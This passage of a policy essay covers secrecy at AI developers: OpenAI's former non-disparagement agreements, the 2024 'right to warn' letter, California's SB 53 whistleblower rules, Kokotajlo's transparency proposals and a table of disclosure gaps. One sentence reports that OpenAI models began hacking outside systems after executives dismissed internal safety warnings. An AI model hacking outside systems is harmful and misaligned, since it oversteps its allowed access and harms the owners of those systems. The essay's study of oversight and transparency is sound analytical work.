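An employee might know that a record is missing when an auditor may never find out. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that spring, and expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman apologised. OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

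Outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed agreements to stay silent. In David Pozen's terms, the agreements were a deep secret, since few people knew there was anything to ask about.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter calling for a "right to warn". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked companies for four commitments:

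- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture in which staff can criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept because it creates a unilateralist's curse, in which one person's misjudgment is enough to release dangerous information. Reporting to an official first reduces the problem. If ten employees each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a dangerous detail, at least one will release it about 65% of the time. If they can only tell a regulator, who independently catches nine in ten such mistakes, the chance of release falls to about 6.5%.

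SB 53 protects employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

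SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A capabilities engineer who discovers a hidden danger may have to rely on California's general law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper, so it grants only part of what the 2024 letter asked for.

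Morrison Foerster notes that New York's law contains no whistleblower protections. Illinois will add some in 2028, and EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers nationwide, including those who report dangers that are not illegal.

An internal channel alone may achieve little. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models began hacking outside systems. An outside recipient of those warnings could have asked the executives why they dismissed them. The recipient also has to be willing to listen. Kokotajlo worries that the White House might side with the company, which is a good reason to let employees choose between state and federal officials.

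### Kokotajlo's proposals

Kokotajlo wanted rules under which no one could build human-level AI in secret without openly breaking a promise. In his essay for AI Futures Project, he first asked chief executives to state publicly that building it in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to try. He then proposed three duties that would begin once a developer's models reached an agreed score on certain benchmarks.

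The developer would publish its internal models' best scores on every capability of interest. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally, to look for flaws and study alignment. It would also publish and keep updating a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The public could comment on the safety case, and employees could criticise it on social media without asking the company first.

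Giving 10,000 people access carries security risks. If one account in 500 were compromised, 20 people would be misusing a model that the developer considered too dangerous to sell. Monitoring would catch some of them, and none would have the model's weights. Someone would also have to choose the 10,000, and in the bird flu case the American government failed to choose even a much shorter list of people. Stephen McAleese counted only about 600 full-time technical AI safety researchers in 2025, so most of the 10,000 would have to come from other fields. A developer could start with a few hundred people and withhold the model's most dangerous biological and hacking capabilities from most of them.

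Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to publishing scores than to publishing a safety case, because scores show how well a model performs without revealing how to build it. The evidence in a safety case may include training methods. To partly address this problem, the developer could publish the whole argument, redact the sensitive evidence, and have an auditor confirm that the evidence supports the argument. Auditors could also check the scores, since a company that fears regulation has a reason to understate them.

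Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, though more people would take part in the debate that informs them. This leads to the objection that transparency changes little if nobody can enforce anything. When a US government agency proposes a regulation, it must answer significant public comments, and a court can strike down the rule if it doesn't. By contrast, a developer that invited comments on its safety case could ignore them.

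Evidence from other industries is mixed. Los Angeles began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the figures with better data and found no such effect. Even if grades work for restaurants, they may not work as well for AI, because people can't avoid the consequences of a dangerous system by choosing a different chatbot, the way diners can avoid a restaurant by eating somewhere else.

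SB 53 makes some disclosures binding, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes or face a fine. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can often say nothing instead.

California may close some of these gaps. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for state safety standards, compulsory independent testing during training and at release, and wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let the state order a dangerous model shut down and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. These are still proposals, and Newsom vetoed a bill with compulsory audits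 in 2024. The federal government may try to override state laws. In February, Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) described President Trump's push for a single national AI policy as a threat to SB 53.

Publishing a safety case still has some value without enforcement. Researchers can find errors that the developer missed, and a developer that wants to be careful will usually correct them. Enforcement matters most for a developer that already knows about a problem and prefers to carry on.

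### Which arrangement covers which information?

The existing rules deal mainly with incidents and the risks of particular models. They reach companies' plans and private beliefs only indirectly.

| Information withheld | Arrangements that cover it | Who learns what, and when | Who can check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous technical detail | Coordinated disclosure, redaction rules | Those who can fix the problem learn first, and the public often learns the details later | Outside experts or auditors with access to the original | Nobody has to review redactions routinely |
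| Internal capabilities | Confidential risk summaries, audits, Kokotajlo's public scores (proposed) | Officials get summaries about every three months, and the public gets a report when a model is released | Auditors, and the EU's AI Office | A model that stays in-house needs no public report under the state laws |
| Incidents | Reporting laws, the EU code, whistleblower rules | Officials learn within hours or days, and the states later produce anonymised annual reports | Regulators, auditors and employees | The state definitions leave out most break-ins that injure nobody |
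| Strategic plans | Published safety frameworks, auditors' access to governance records | The public sees general safety policies, and auditors may see how the company makes decisions | Auditors and board committees | Lobbying plans, training schedules and offers to rivals mostly stay private |
| Sincere beliefs about risk | Whistleblower rules, bans on false statements, employees' freedom to criticise safety cases (proposed) | Officials or the public learn when someone chooses to speak | Colleagues, and courts if a statement is misleading | No rule makes people disclose what they believe |
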